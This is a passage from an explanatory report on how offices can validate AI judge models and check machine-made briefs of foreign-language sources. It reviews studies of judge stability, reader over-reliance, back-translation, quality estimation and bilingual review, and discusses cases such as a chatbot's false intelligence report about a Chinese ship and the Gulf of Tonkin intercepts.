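In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) had six models decide whether Telegram posts and news reports described human rights violations or attacks on human rights defenders, changing only the language of the instructions. F1, which combines precision and recall, varied by less than 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, but by 0.35 to 0.40 for LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. With instructions in Lingala or Burmese, LLaMA and Mistral wrongly reported a violation in more than 80 percent of the texts that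 contained none.

The study concludes that a model's stability depends on its alignment (training to follow instructions as people intend) rather than its size. The evidence doesn't separate the two, because both unstable models were also very small. A stable average can also hide changes in individual verdicts. DeepSeek's F1 barely changed, but its decisions in every other language tested differed significantly from its decisions in English.

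Mehrabi and colleagues found that the same change in instructions can raise one judge's scores and lower another's. They had four open models grade texts in 27 languages, some written by people and some translated by machine. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points out of 5 and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Gemma had given unusually low grades under plain English instructions, which may explain part of its rise. For summaries, the choice of judge accounted for about 44 percent of the variation in scores, and the style of instructions for about 6 percent. An office that changes its judge therefore can't compare the new scores with the old ones.

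Judging is also harder when the answer isn't simply true or false. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, had models compare claims with policy research reports. It used six categories of truthfulness to separate problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions. The models chose the right category only 48 to 54 percent of the time. Guessing among six equally common categories would give about 17 percent, so the models had some skill, but not enough for an office to rely on them to identify what is wrong with a sentence. A simple "supported" or "not supported" is probably easier to get right, and a person can then work out the kind of error.

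### Validating a judge in each language

An office should validate its judge model separately for each language, using both real briefs and briefs with planted errors. Planted errors test whether the judge catches specific dangerous mistakes, while real briefs test how it handles the mistakes the summarizing system actually makes, which may be subtler.

For the real briefs, people who read both languages should mark each sentence as supported or not before they see the judge's verdict. Min and colleagues sampled an earlier dataset whose annotators had seen a model's suggested label, and found that 95 percent of the wrong labels in the sample matched the suggestion. Two readers should mark some of the same briefs independently. If they often disagree, the office can't expect the judge to agree with both.

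A reader plants errors by taking sentences that the others have confirmed as accurate and changing one thing in each. The changes should cover the mistakes that would matter most, such as a reversed negation, a wrong number, swapped actors, or an allegation reported as fact. The unchanged sentences stay in the test to measure false alarms. Omissions need a separate test, in which the reader removes a needed point from the brief and the judge checks whether the brief contains that specific point.

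People should write these changes, or at least check them. The RAND team had to correct much of the text its systems produced when generating claims, and Alfano and colleagues found that a small Qwen model struggled to insert errors into summaries. Changing the source is a good alternative. For example, a Persian speaker changes "suspend" to "end" in a copy of the article, the system writes a brief from that copy, and the judge compares the brief with the original article. The error then appears in natural prose, as it would in a real brief.

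The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Russian | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 46 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| Accurate sentences wrongly flagged | 3 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 93% | 79% |

The Persian score is close to the best STEMF judge's average, yet the judge missed 19 of the 50 errors. Because the sample is small, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. The office should also check each kind of error separately, because a judge that catches every wrong number may still miss most reversed negations.

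These results help the office interpret the judge's later verdicts. If the judge flags a share $r$ of all sentences, catches a share $d$ of the errors and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the accurate sentences, the estimated share of sentences with an error is

$$e = \frac{r - f}{d - f}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 10 percent of sentences in both languages. The estimated error rate is then about 5 percent for Russian and 10 percent for Persian, so **the same judge can give two languages equal scores even when one has twice as many errors as the other**. If the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones, the true rates are higher than these estimates.

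The office should then test how stable the judge's verdicts are. It can run the judge several times with identical instructions to see how often the verdict changes by chance, then translate the instructions and see whether it changes more often. It also helps to add a second judge from a different company and have a human reader check the sentences on which the two disagree. Agreement between them proves less, because both may misread the same Persian phrase.

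The validation applies only to the model, instructions and kind of source tested. An office that keeps the test set private and reruns it after every update can notice when a new version of the judge gets worse at Persian while improving in English. An office with no Khmer reader can't do any of this for Khmer, and it should not treat a judge's high score for a Khmer brief as evidence that the brief is faithful.

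## Checking a brief before anyone acts on it

An office with a validated judge can estimate how often its briefs contain errors, but an official about to act on one brief needs to know whether that brief is right. Seven kinds of check can help, from a text search that takes a second to a bilingual reviewer who may need 20 minutes or more. These checks matter more because readers don't reliably notice errors by themselves.

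### Do readers notice?

The evidence suggests that people mostly follow a summary. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes an experiment by Alessa's team, whose tone scores appeared earlier. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, against 52 percent for the originals. The team had picked summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, so the gap shows what a bad summary can do, not what a typical one does. (The university reports this as "32% more likely", but the difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62 percent more purchases.)

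Those participants saw only one version. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people in the United States both an AI summary and customer reviews, in varying order, and asked for their opinion after each. Whichever came first anchored their judgment. Reviews could still change an opinion that a summary had formed, but summaries had less influence when they came second. Participants preferred the reviews and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. Unlike a shopper, an official who can't read Persian usually has no other text to read after the summary.

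Some people don't realize they have read a summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20 percent of participants answered wrongly when asked whether their search results had included one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. Having to find a Persian speaker adds a lot of work to checking a brief.

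Training may help. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed wrong AI recommendations 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the general public. But cadets also differ from the public in ways other than training, and the task involved identification rather than reading. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) found that people who didn't know both languages relied too much on flawed translations, but reconsidered after experiencing the effect of an error. An office could therefore give new readers a few briefs with planted errors and then show them what they missed.

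Readers who can consult the source report errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries of patients' records. One summary described a "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve as "severe". According to *OmitEHR* (2026), the physicians flagged 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations. These counts leave out errors that nobody noticed, and the physicians could read the language of the record.

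None of these experiments gave officials a brief of foreign sources that contained a known error, but their results make it unwise to assume that a busy reader will catch one.

### Tracing each claim to a passage

The easiest check requires the system to support every sentence in the brief with a sentence copied word for word from the Persian original, with a translation beside it. A program then searches the original for each copied sentence. If it finds no match, the model altered the quotation or made it up.

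Checking that each quotation appears in the source catches claims with no basis there, such as a minister's name that the model added from its training data. It can't show that a genuine passage supports the claim. If the model wrote "end" for "suspend" in the brief, it may well repeat the mistake when it translates the passage. A quotation can also omit a condition, as when "does not rule out suspending inspections" is quoted without the "if talks fail" that follows it in the newspaper. The system should therefore show the whole sentence and the sentences around it.

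A brief should show source passages next to the claims they support, not behind a link. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT's users hovered over references about 22 percent of the time and clicked on them about 12 percent of the time. These were the highest rates among the systems tested, yet satisfaction stayed high. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people were more confident in an AI answer simply because it had sources. A link can therefore make readers trust a claim more even if they don't check it.

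Many tools also explain in English why a passage supports a claim. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) gives a reason to be wary of these explanations. It tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts, and recognizing hate speech. The models labelled each text, copied out the words that justified the label, and explained their choice in either the text's language or English.

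The study compared the copied words with those that people had marked as the reasons. It then hid the copied words and asked for the label again. If the model really depended on them, the label should change. The measure, called comprehensiveness, is the share of labels that do:

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}\left(f(x_i) \neq f(x_i \text{ without } e_i)\right),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the label for text $x_i$, $e_i$ stands for the copied words, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the labels differ, as in the tone score. The table gives Qwen's results for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

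| Language of the text | Match with human reasons: explained in that language | Explained in English | Comprehensiveness: explained in that language | Explained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.597 | 0.516 | 0.577 | 0.507 |
| Hindi | 0.417 | 0.467 | 0.719 | 0.461 |
| Arabic | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.659 | 0.484 |
| Bengali | 0.375 | 0.507 | 0.488 | 0.419 |

Asking for English lowered comprehensiveness in all 24 comparisons across tasks, languages and both models, and 19 of the drops were statistically significant. The models' reasons matched human reasons more closely in 16 of the 24, but in only half of the hate speech comparisons. Accuracy barely changed, so the models didn't understand the texts any worse.

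In one example, a model was given a Hindi text in which it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The model had to decide whether she used an umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation cited both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding them changed its answer. Its English explanation cited only the rain, and hiding that didn't change the answer.

These were labelling tasks, and larger models may behave differently. For a brief, whether the passage supports the claim also matters more than which words the model relied on. A checker can judge that support by reading a good translation of the passage and ignoring the model's explanation, which may sound convincing regardless of what the model did.

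Tracing a summary's claims back to the source can't reveal omissions. *OmitEHR* describes a method for medical records that starts from the source instead. A model ranks the record's sentences by importance, checks whether the summary covers the top ones, and lists any that are missing. Checking only the top sentences limits the work for long records. An office could do the same with a long broadcast, but the ranking would have to reflect the decision at hand.

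### Comparing names, numbers and negations

A program can extract the numbers, dates and names from each sentence of the brief and from the source passage it summarizes, convert numerals and calendar dates to a common format, and list any differences. This takes very little computing time, so it can be done for every brief.

Numbers deserve an automated check. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*, tested translation between Chinese and English on business data and found error rates as high as 20 percent for large units such as "million" and "billion". The 20 percent figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and leading models probably do better. The check has to compare units as well as digits. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a Danish translation of a legal question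 in which a 200-acre tract later became "200 hektar", about two and a half times the area.

Names are also often mistranslated. In *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), annotators found errors in 459 of 650 translations from English into Korean, and 266 of those involved a wrong name. That rate doesn't apply to briefs, because the test sentences were full of names and were translated from English. Checking names by matching them across scripts also produces false alarms, because one Arabic name can have several correct English spellings.

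Negation is harder to check automatically. The same verb may be translated as "refused to sign" or "did not sign", and only the second contains "not". In Persian, the negative prefix begins with the letter *n*, but so do ordinary verbs such as *nevesht*, "wrote", so the program has to analyse the grammar. A person should check any mismatch before calling it an error.

Flagging rare words also helps. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts assessed three commercial models' English translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. Critical errors clustered around technical terms that rarely or never occur in Greek literature, so counting how often each term occurs there could show an expert where to look. In a modern brief, the rare terms might be names of weapon parts or legal procedures.

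None of these comparisons detects a sentence that has the right words in the wrong roles. For example, "the army accuses the militia" and "the militia accuses the army" contain the same names and no numbers, so comparing names and numbers would not reveal the error.

### Back-translation

Back-translation means translating a text back into its original language and comparing the result with the original. It can hide an error in two ways.

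One problem is that back-translation can reverse the original mistake and so hide it. A system that translates the Russian threat from the earlier section as "show them Kuzma's mother" misleads the English reader, but translating the phrase back word for word restores the correct Russian idiom. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of translated manuals for farm implements, cites early work that found the same with "tit for tat". This also happens with Persian, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". If a translator calls a female minister "he", translating back restores the original pronoun, and the two Persian texts match.

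Translating a summary back into the source language can also hide an error by correcting it. Language models tend to produce sensible sentences, so they may turn a garbled translation back into one that matches the original. Translating back can also add an error to a translation that was correct.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether back-translation helps. Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 English sentences from emergency-room discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, and said whether they would give each translation to a patient. They decided first without help, then with either a back-translation (35 physicians) or a label from a quality estimation program predicting how much of the meaning had survived (30 physicians). Bilingual physicians had already judged each translation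 and its risk. The table gives the share of correct decisions for four of the riskier sentences.

| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

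Back-translation was much better than quality estimation for catching dangerous errors, but quality estimation did more to help physicians recognize good translations. Part of back-translation's advantage may therefore have come from making physicians more cautious. On a score that rewards correct decisions in proportion to the physician's confidence and penalizes wrong ones, the quality estimation group improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while the back-translation group improved only from 7.9 to 8.6. Physicians also had less confidence in back-translation as a clinical tool, rating it 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for quality estimation.

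In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) followed this up with newer kinds of help. They asked 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish whether 20 translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to share. Ten were safe and ten needed review by a bilingual person, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Help provided | Correct decisions | Right decisions changed to wrong ones |
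|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from both texts | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| Explanation by a language model | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% | 10.0% |

The difference between the two most effective kinds of help could be due to chance. With every kind of help except the model's explanation, people were significantly better at approving good translations than at stopping bad ones. Even with the best help, they made the wrong decision nearly a quarter of the time.

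Both experiments tested people who could read the original but not the translation. Someone relying on an English brief of a Persian article can read the brief but not the article. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that back-translation would not suit such readers, since it would turn the English back into Persian.

A program can make the comparison instead. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) translated English versions of Buddhist texts back into Pali, their original language, and measured how much of the original wording reappeared. Reviewing the worst-scoring 20 percent of a 3,000-item sample would have found 67.1 percent of the major errors, though fewer than one in four of the items in that 20 percent had one. The sample contained unusually many risky passages, so an office's figures would probably differ.

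The method works for a full translation or for the translated passages behind a brief's claims. Comparing a whole brief with a whole article this way would flag everything the brief rightly leaves out.

### Quality estimation

A quality estimation program takes a source and its translation and predicts how good the translation is. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes two Google systems that produce the usual forms of output. One gives a single score, and the other marks the faulty words with the type and severity of each error.

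An office that translates whole articles can score every sentence and send the lowest-scoring ones to a Persian speaker, starting with those behind the brief's main claims. But a good score is a poor reason to release a translation. In the hospital study, nine translations carried a moderate or greater risk. The program put only two of them in the lowest of its three bands and labelled two others fully consistent with the source.

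Locating errors remains difficult. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports the results of a 2025 competition in which programs had to mark the faulty characters in translations. The best reached an F1 of 9 to 13 percent, compared with 47 percent for people. This may be why highlighting errors helped so little in the Spanish experiment, although the highlights were also on text that participants couldn't read. They might be more useful on an English brief.

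Most of these programs look for translation errors, so they are little help in checking the summarizer's work. If a brief changes a correctly translated "may" to "will", the translation still correctly gets a high score.

### Questions answered from both texts

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a way for people to check a translation into a language they don't know. A model extracts facts from the English source and turns them into questions. It answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the translation after it has been translated back into English. Where the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. The score is the average similarity between the two sets of answers.

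The check worked well on errors the team had planted in translations into five languages. Scores averaged 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings. Real errors in medical translations were much harder to detect. Translations without errors averaged 0.736 and those with a critical error 0.688, so the score alone is weak evidence of whether any one sentence contains a critical error.

Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject each medical translation. Decisions based on AskQE matched those implied by professional error annotations 75.75 percent of the time, compared with 68.85 percent for a back-translation score and about 60 to 64 percent for quality estimation programs. The simulation involved no people, but the later experiment with 73 participants showed that people can use the questions.

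The check had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", which makes it less useful for finding framing shifts. It also misses the kinds of errors that back-translation misses.

For a reader of English briefs, the questions should instead come from the list of points the decision depends on. A model answers them from the brief alone and then, in a separate request, from a new translation of the source. In the AskQE tests, answering in English from a translation worked better than answering across languages. For an invented brief that reads "The ministry will suspend inspections", the result might look like this.

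| Question | Answer from the brief | Answer from a separate translation |
|---|---|---|
| What might the ministry do? | Suspend inspections | Suspend inspections |
| How certain is it? | It will happen | Not ruled out |
| On what condition? | Not stated | If talks fail |
| According to whom? | Not stated | Two officials |

Four questions are enough to find both the framing shift and the omissions. But Fox and colleagues found that their methods for detecting omissions failed when a note left a fact out of its main place and restated it elsewhere. A brief could likewise state the threat without its condition and mention "conditional threats" three paragraphs later, where a hurried official might not connect the two.

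### A second, different model

A second model can retranslate the original, write its own brief or grade the first brief. This finds mistakes that only the first model makes, and works in any language that both models handle well. The experts who assessed the Galen translations likewise advise non-specialists not to rely on a single translation as evidence.

Two models are less independent than they look. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, although chance would give 33 percent. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. (Some of that agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since good models that agree on the right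 answer would then count as wrong together.)

Models probably share mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text, where the same phrases are common and the same ones are rare or missing. Given an ambiguous Persian sentence, they all tend to choose the more usual reading. A model that grades a brief will then approve a mistake it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated weaker models that shared their wrong answers.

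Switching to a different type of AI judge may not fix the mistakes made by the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions, and the two types made many of the same mistakes. The results don't separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

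A second model is a more useful check if it receives the original text instead of the first model's translation and translates the key passages before it sees the brief. Disagreement between the models is stronger evidence of an error than agreement is of accuracy, especially for rare terms, idioms and low-resource languages.

### A bilingual reviewer

A person who reads both languages can find all three kinds of distortion, including those that involve an editorial's tone or a condition stated two paragraphs later. CNTI's *AI Transcription and Translation in Journalism* (2025), a review of 55 studies and articles, concludes that human review is still necessary, particularly for text the public will read. It cites a study of news translated for Tanzania in which about 13 percent of sentences had flaws, many of them small, such as "street food" becoming "food of the road". The review found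 no research on what level of accuracy is good enough, which it describes as a value judgment.

Reviewers miss errors too. People scored only 47 percent in the error-marking competition, which suggests that even trained annotators often disagree about where a translation goes wrong. Automatic marks can help. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites work in which people who revised a program's marks, instead of starting from scratch, found errors that had been missed and saved up to 12 percent of their time. But annotators in the study by Min and colleagues made mistakes mostly by accepting a model's suggestion. The shopping experiment suggests a similar risk, since whatever people read first shaped their judgment.

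A reviewer should read the original passage before the brief and look at the automatic marks last. If the reviewer has 20 minutes, reading the passages behind the decisive claims in full, with the text around them, is better than skimming everything. A short look through the rest of the source can then show whether the brief left out something important.

### What two checks catch together

Suppose an office produces 200 briefs, and 10 contain a critical error. A check that catches 70 percent of critical errors and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound briefs will flag 7 bad briefs and 19 good ones, and miss the other 3 bad ones. If each flagged brief takes 20 minutes to review, all 26 will take almost nine hours, with nearly three quarters of that time spent on sound briefs.

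The office then adds another check, which catches 60 percent of critical errors by itself. What matters is how many it catches among the 3 that got through. If there are $E$ errors, the first check catches a share $c$ of them, and the added check catches a share $d$ of those the first missed, the number left is

$$L = E\,(1 - c)(1 - d).$$

If the checks fail independently, $d$ is 0.6 and $L$ is 1.2, or about one brief. If the added check catches only errors that the first check already caught, $d$ is 0 and all 3 briefs remain.

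The Pali study suggests that real checks can miss many of the same errors. Its figures imply about 207 major errors in the sample. Back-translation caught 139, and another automatic score, based mainly on how unusual the source text was, caught 147, but 128 of these were the same errors. The second score caught 71 percent of all major errors, but only 19 of the 68 (28 percent) that back-translation missed. Together the two checks missed 49, whereas independent checks with the same catch rates would have missed about 20.

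| How the added check behaves | Share of the missed errors it catches | Bad briefs left out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 60% | 1.2 |
| With the same relative loss as in the Pali study | 24% | 2.3 |
| Fails on every brief the first check missed | 0% | 3 |

The added check also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 10 percent of the 171 sound briefs that passed the first check, the reviewer gets about 17 more to read. Sending on only the briefs that both checks flag would save time, but it would be a mistake because independent checks would then catch about 4 of the 10 bad briefs, fewer than either does alone.

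**An office should choose its next check based on which errors it catches that the existing checks miss.** It can measure this by planting errors in briefs and recording which checks find each one. If the office already uses a model judge, adding a simple comparison of the numbers in the source and the brief may help more than adding a second model judge, even if the comparison catches far fewer errors overall.

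### Which check finds what

The ratings in the table combine the evidence above with judgement, because most of the experiments tested translations, not briefs.

| Check | Hallucination | Omission | Framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing claims to passages | Good for claims with no source, weak for mistranslations | None, unless it also runs from source to brief | Some, if the reader sees the full passage |
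| Comparing names, numbers and negations | Good for numbers and dates, partial for names and negation | Little | Little |
| Back-translation | Some mistranslations, but not those that reverse themselves | Only what the translator dropped | Little |
| Quality estimation | Some mistranslations | Only what the translator dropped | Little |
| Questions answered from both texts | Good where a question covers the point | Good for points on the list | Some, if questions ask who said it and how certain it is |
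| A second, different model | Good for errors that the models don't share | Weak, unless it checks a list point by point | Some |
| A bilingual reviewer | Good | Good with time to read the source | The best available |

### Ten minutes without the language

A reader who knows no Persian and has no colleague to ask can still do a useful check in ten minutes if the brief comes with its sources and the original passage for each claim.

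1. **One minute, before reading the brief.** Write down the decision and the two or three facts it depends on, including any condition or deadline.
2. **Two minutes.** Find the sentence in the brief for each fact. Note any fact that is missing, and any claim that doesn't say who made it.
3. **Two minutes.** Copy the original passage for each of those sentences and search for it in the source. This works in any script. Compare the digits, dates and units, using a chart of Persian numerals if necessary.
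4. **Four minutes.** Put each passage, with the sentences before and after it, into an approved translation tool from a different company, without showing it the brief. Compare who acts, whether there is a "not", how certain the claim is, and what conditions apply.
5. **One minute.** Mark each decisive fact as matched, mismatched or not found. Send any mismatch or missing passage to someone who reads Persian, and don't act on that fact until they answer.

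Even if everything matches, this check can miss a shared mistranslation or an important paragraph elsewhere in the source. A match may be enough for a background note, but a Persian speaker should still read the passages before anyone makes a decision that is hard to reverse.

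## Deciding who checks and who may release a brief

A check protects an official only if someone is required to do it and has the authority to hold the brief back. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that a chatbot had got wrong. Officials examined the evidence behind the report closely only after military aircraft had taken off.

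### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to the intelligence report, which had gone out across the US military, a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

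Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were preparing to board when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

| Stage | What happened | Check that seems to have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot | It drew a conclusion about the cargo from public and secret material | Comparing the conclusion with the manifest data |
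| Writing the report | AI put the conclusion into the standard format | A note that a chatbot had reached the conclusion |
| Circulating the report | It went out across the military | A second reader with access to the underlying intelligence |
| Planning the boarding | Aircraft took off and a boarding party got ready | The same reading, before the aircraft left |

The last column is an inference, since a reviewer may have read the report early on and missed the error. The operation stopped because officials read the evidence, an ordinary check that the analyst could have made at the start. Schuler doesn't say whether a rule required the officials to look again or someone just happened to ask.

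The account comes entirely from four unnamed people. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, had not responded when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

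None of these accounts mentions translation, so the case is evidence about the briefing chain (the route from a model's output to an order) but not about how often models misread foreign sources. If the manifest was in English, a bilingual reviewer would have had no advantage over anyone else who read it.

The retellings also shift the framing slightly. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a CNN passage in which one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Feng, writing for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, credits both remarks to CNN's "sources", in the plural. Slashdot's own headline omits the source and presents the near-war as fact.

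CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets, The Maritime Executive reports. A few days after the story appeared, three US senators demanded investigations into reported AI failures in military and intelligence operations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

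### The Gulf of Tonkin, with human translators

It is fair to compare AI with real offices, where people sometimes mistranslate material or pass it on dishonestly. In August 1964, US intelligence had human linguists and analysts, yet its report of a battle that never took place helped to start a much larger war.

North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* on 2 August. Two nights later, the *Maddox* and a second destroyer reported another attack. President Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnam within hours, and on 7 August Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia. Intercepted North Vietnamese messages seemed to confirm the second attack.

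Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), re-examined the intercepts and concluded that there had been no attack on 4 August. The agency declassified his study, *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, in 2005. One intercept appeared to order boats to prepare for military operations that night, but the North Vietnamese navy was salvaging two boats damaged on 2 August. A US listening station in the Philippines translated another message as a North Vietnamese report that they had sacrificed two "comrades". The version that NSA issued had "ships" instead, which sounded like the result of a sea battle. Hanyok could not check which word was right because the Vietnamese text was missing from the files.

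The omissions did even more damage, because the reports sent to the Pentagon and the White House left out almost 90 percent of the intercepts that would have contradicted the story. Hanyok thought the first misreading was probably an honest mistake, but that mid-level staff soon discovered it and covered it up.

All three kinds of distortion can therefore occur without AI, and the readers in Washington depended on an English text as much as the commanders in 2026 did. The officials in 2026 stopped once they found the chatbot's error, whereas the NSA staff had a mistake of their own to hide. An analyst who submits a chatbot's work also has a career to protect, so the person who clears a brief shouldn't report to the person who produced it. A second precaution is to store the original with the brief, so that it doesn't go missing like the Vietnamese text.

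Neither case says anything about how often such errors happen, because both are famous for being extreme. People can also be too quick to blame AI. After a US missile killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school in 2026, critics suspected that AI had chosen the target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people. (That account relies on unnamed sources too.)

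### What the intelligence directives require

US intelligence agencies already have rules about sources and uncertainty. The Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, on analytic standards, and Directive 206, on sourcing, in January 2015. Both apply to analytic products however an analyst drafts them, although neither mentions language models.

| What analysts must do | What that means for a brief written by a model |
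|---|---|
| Describe the quality and credibility of sources (203) | Name the outlet and say who controls it |
| Express and explain uncertainty about major judgments (203) | Keep the source's own hedges, and give the office's doubts separately |
| Distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments (203) | Mark every sentence that the model inferred and didn't find in a source |
| Cite the sources behind the analysis (206) | Cite the foreign original as well as any translation |

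The third row is most relevant to the Chinese ship. If the report had said that a chatbot inferred the presence of nuclear components from manifest data, commanders might have asked to see the data before launching aircraft.

Directive 203 also gives words of likelihood a numerical meaning. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Suppose a Persian newspaper predicts that talks will probably fail, and the model's cross-lingual brief says "The talks are likely to fail." An American official will read the newspaper's prediction as the agency's own estimate of 55 to 80 percent. "The newspaper expects the talks to fail" makes the source of the prediction clear. The directive also tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, so a doubt about the translation should go in a separate sentence.

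The directives have two weaknesses here. First, they cover analytic products, and an office could argue that a plain summary of last night's television isn't one. That argument fails once the summary interprets the news, as Gemini's reports on Iran did. Second, an analyst can comply with a sourcing rule in form only. Gemini, for example, attached a citation to a date that did not exist. Someone has to open the citation, and the directives don't specify whether that person must be able to read the source's language.

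### 23 minutes saved per asylum case

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives figures on the use of an AI tool that summarized asylum interview transcripts for the staff who decide the claims.

The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. But 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. Fewer than half of the users surveyed said the tool gave them correct information.

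The 9 percent figure is hard to interpret as an error rate because it includes summaries whose only fault may have been a missing reference and can't include errors that nobody noticed. A missing reference is still a serious fault, because the reference lets a caseworker find the passage and check it.

The time saved matters for any release rule. Saving 23 minutes per case adds up to about 38 hours over 100 cases. If a caseworker then spent 20 minutes comparing each summary with its transcript, the checking would take up 33 of those hours. The saving is large only if people check selectively, so the office has to decide what they may skip.

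The trial also tested only the summarising step of a cross-lingual brief, not the translation. Many applicants speak through an interpreter, and the transcript records the interpreter's English. If the interpreter said "arrested" where the applicant had said "questioned", the summary could match the transcript and still misstate the claim. A wrong refusal can send someone back to danger, so a caseworker should at least read the transcript passages a refusal depends on, and get a recording or a second interpreter if the wording is disputed.

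### Should AI do linguists' work?

The case for AI is strongest where nobody would otherwise have read the material. OODA Loop carries a report about US Marines who used generative AI at sea to sort through thousands of foreign articles, images and videos. Captain Kristin Enzenauer used language models to translate and summarize foreign news. Two officers said the system was far faster than doing the work by hand, but nobody in that account measured whether the summaries were right.

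Software also covers languages for which an office may never find a linguist. According to Fortune (2024), Primer AI, which lists two unnamed intelligence agencies among its customers, offers search in 100 languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examines Google's and Microsoft's translation of pandemic material. Of the 37 languages in its test set, 36 now have a commercial translation system, though the translations may still be poor.

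The Foreign Policy Research Institute accepts that AI beats people on quantity, speed and cost, but considers it unfit for serious military work. It makes these objections, among others:

- Models repeat the biases of their training data. Translating "combatant" as male by default could send an inquiry after the wrong person.
- Some languages lack the necessary text. Swahili has some 200 million speakers but too little training data, and Uzbek has gaps in its military vocabulary.
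- Having people correct the output is too slow for a military campaign, since a machine translation can need three corrections per sentence.
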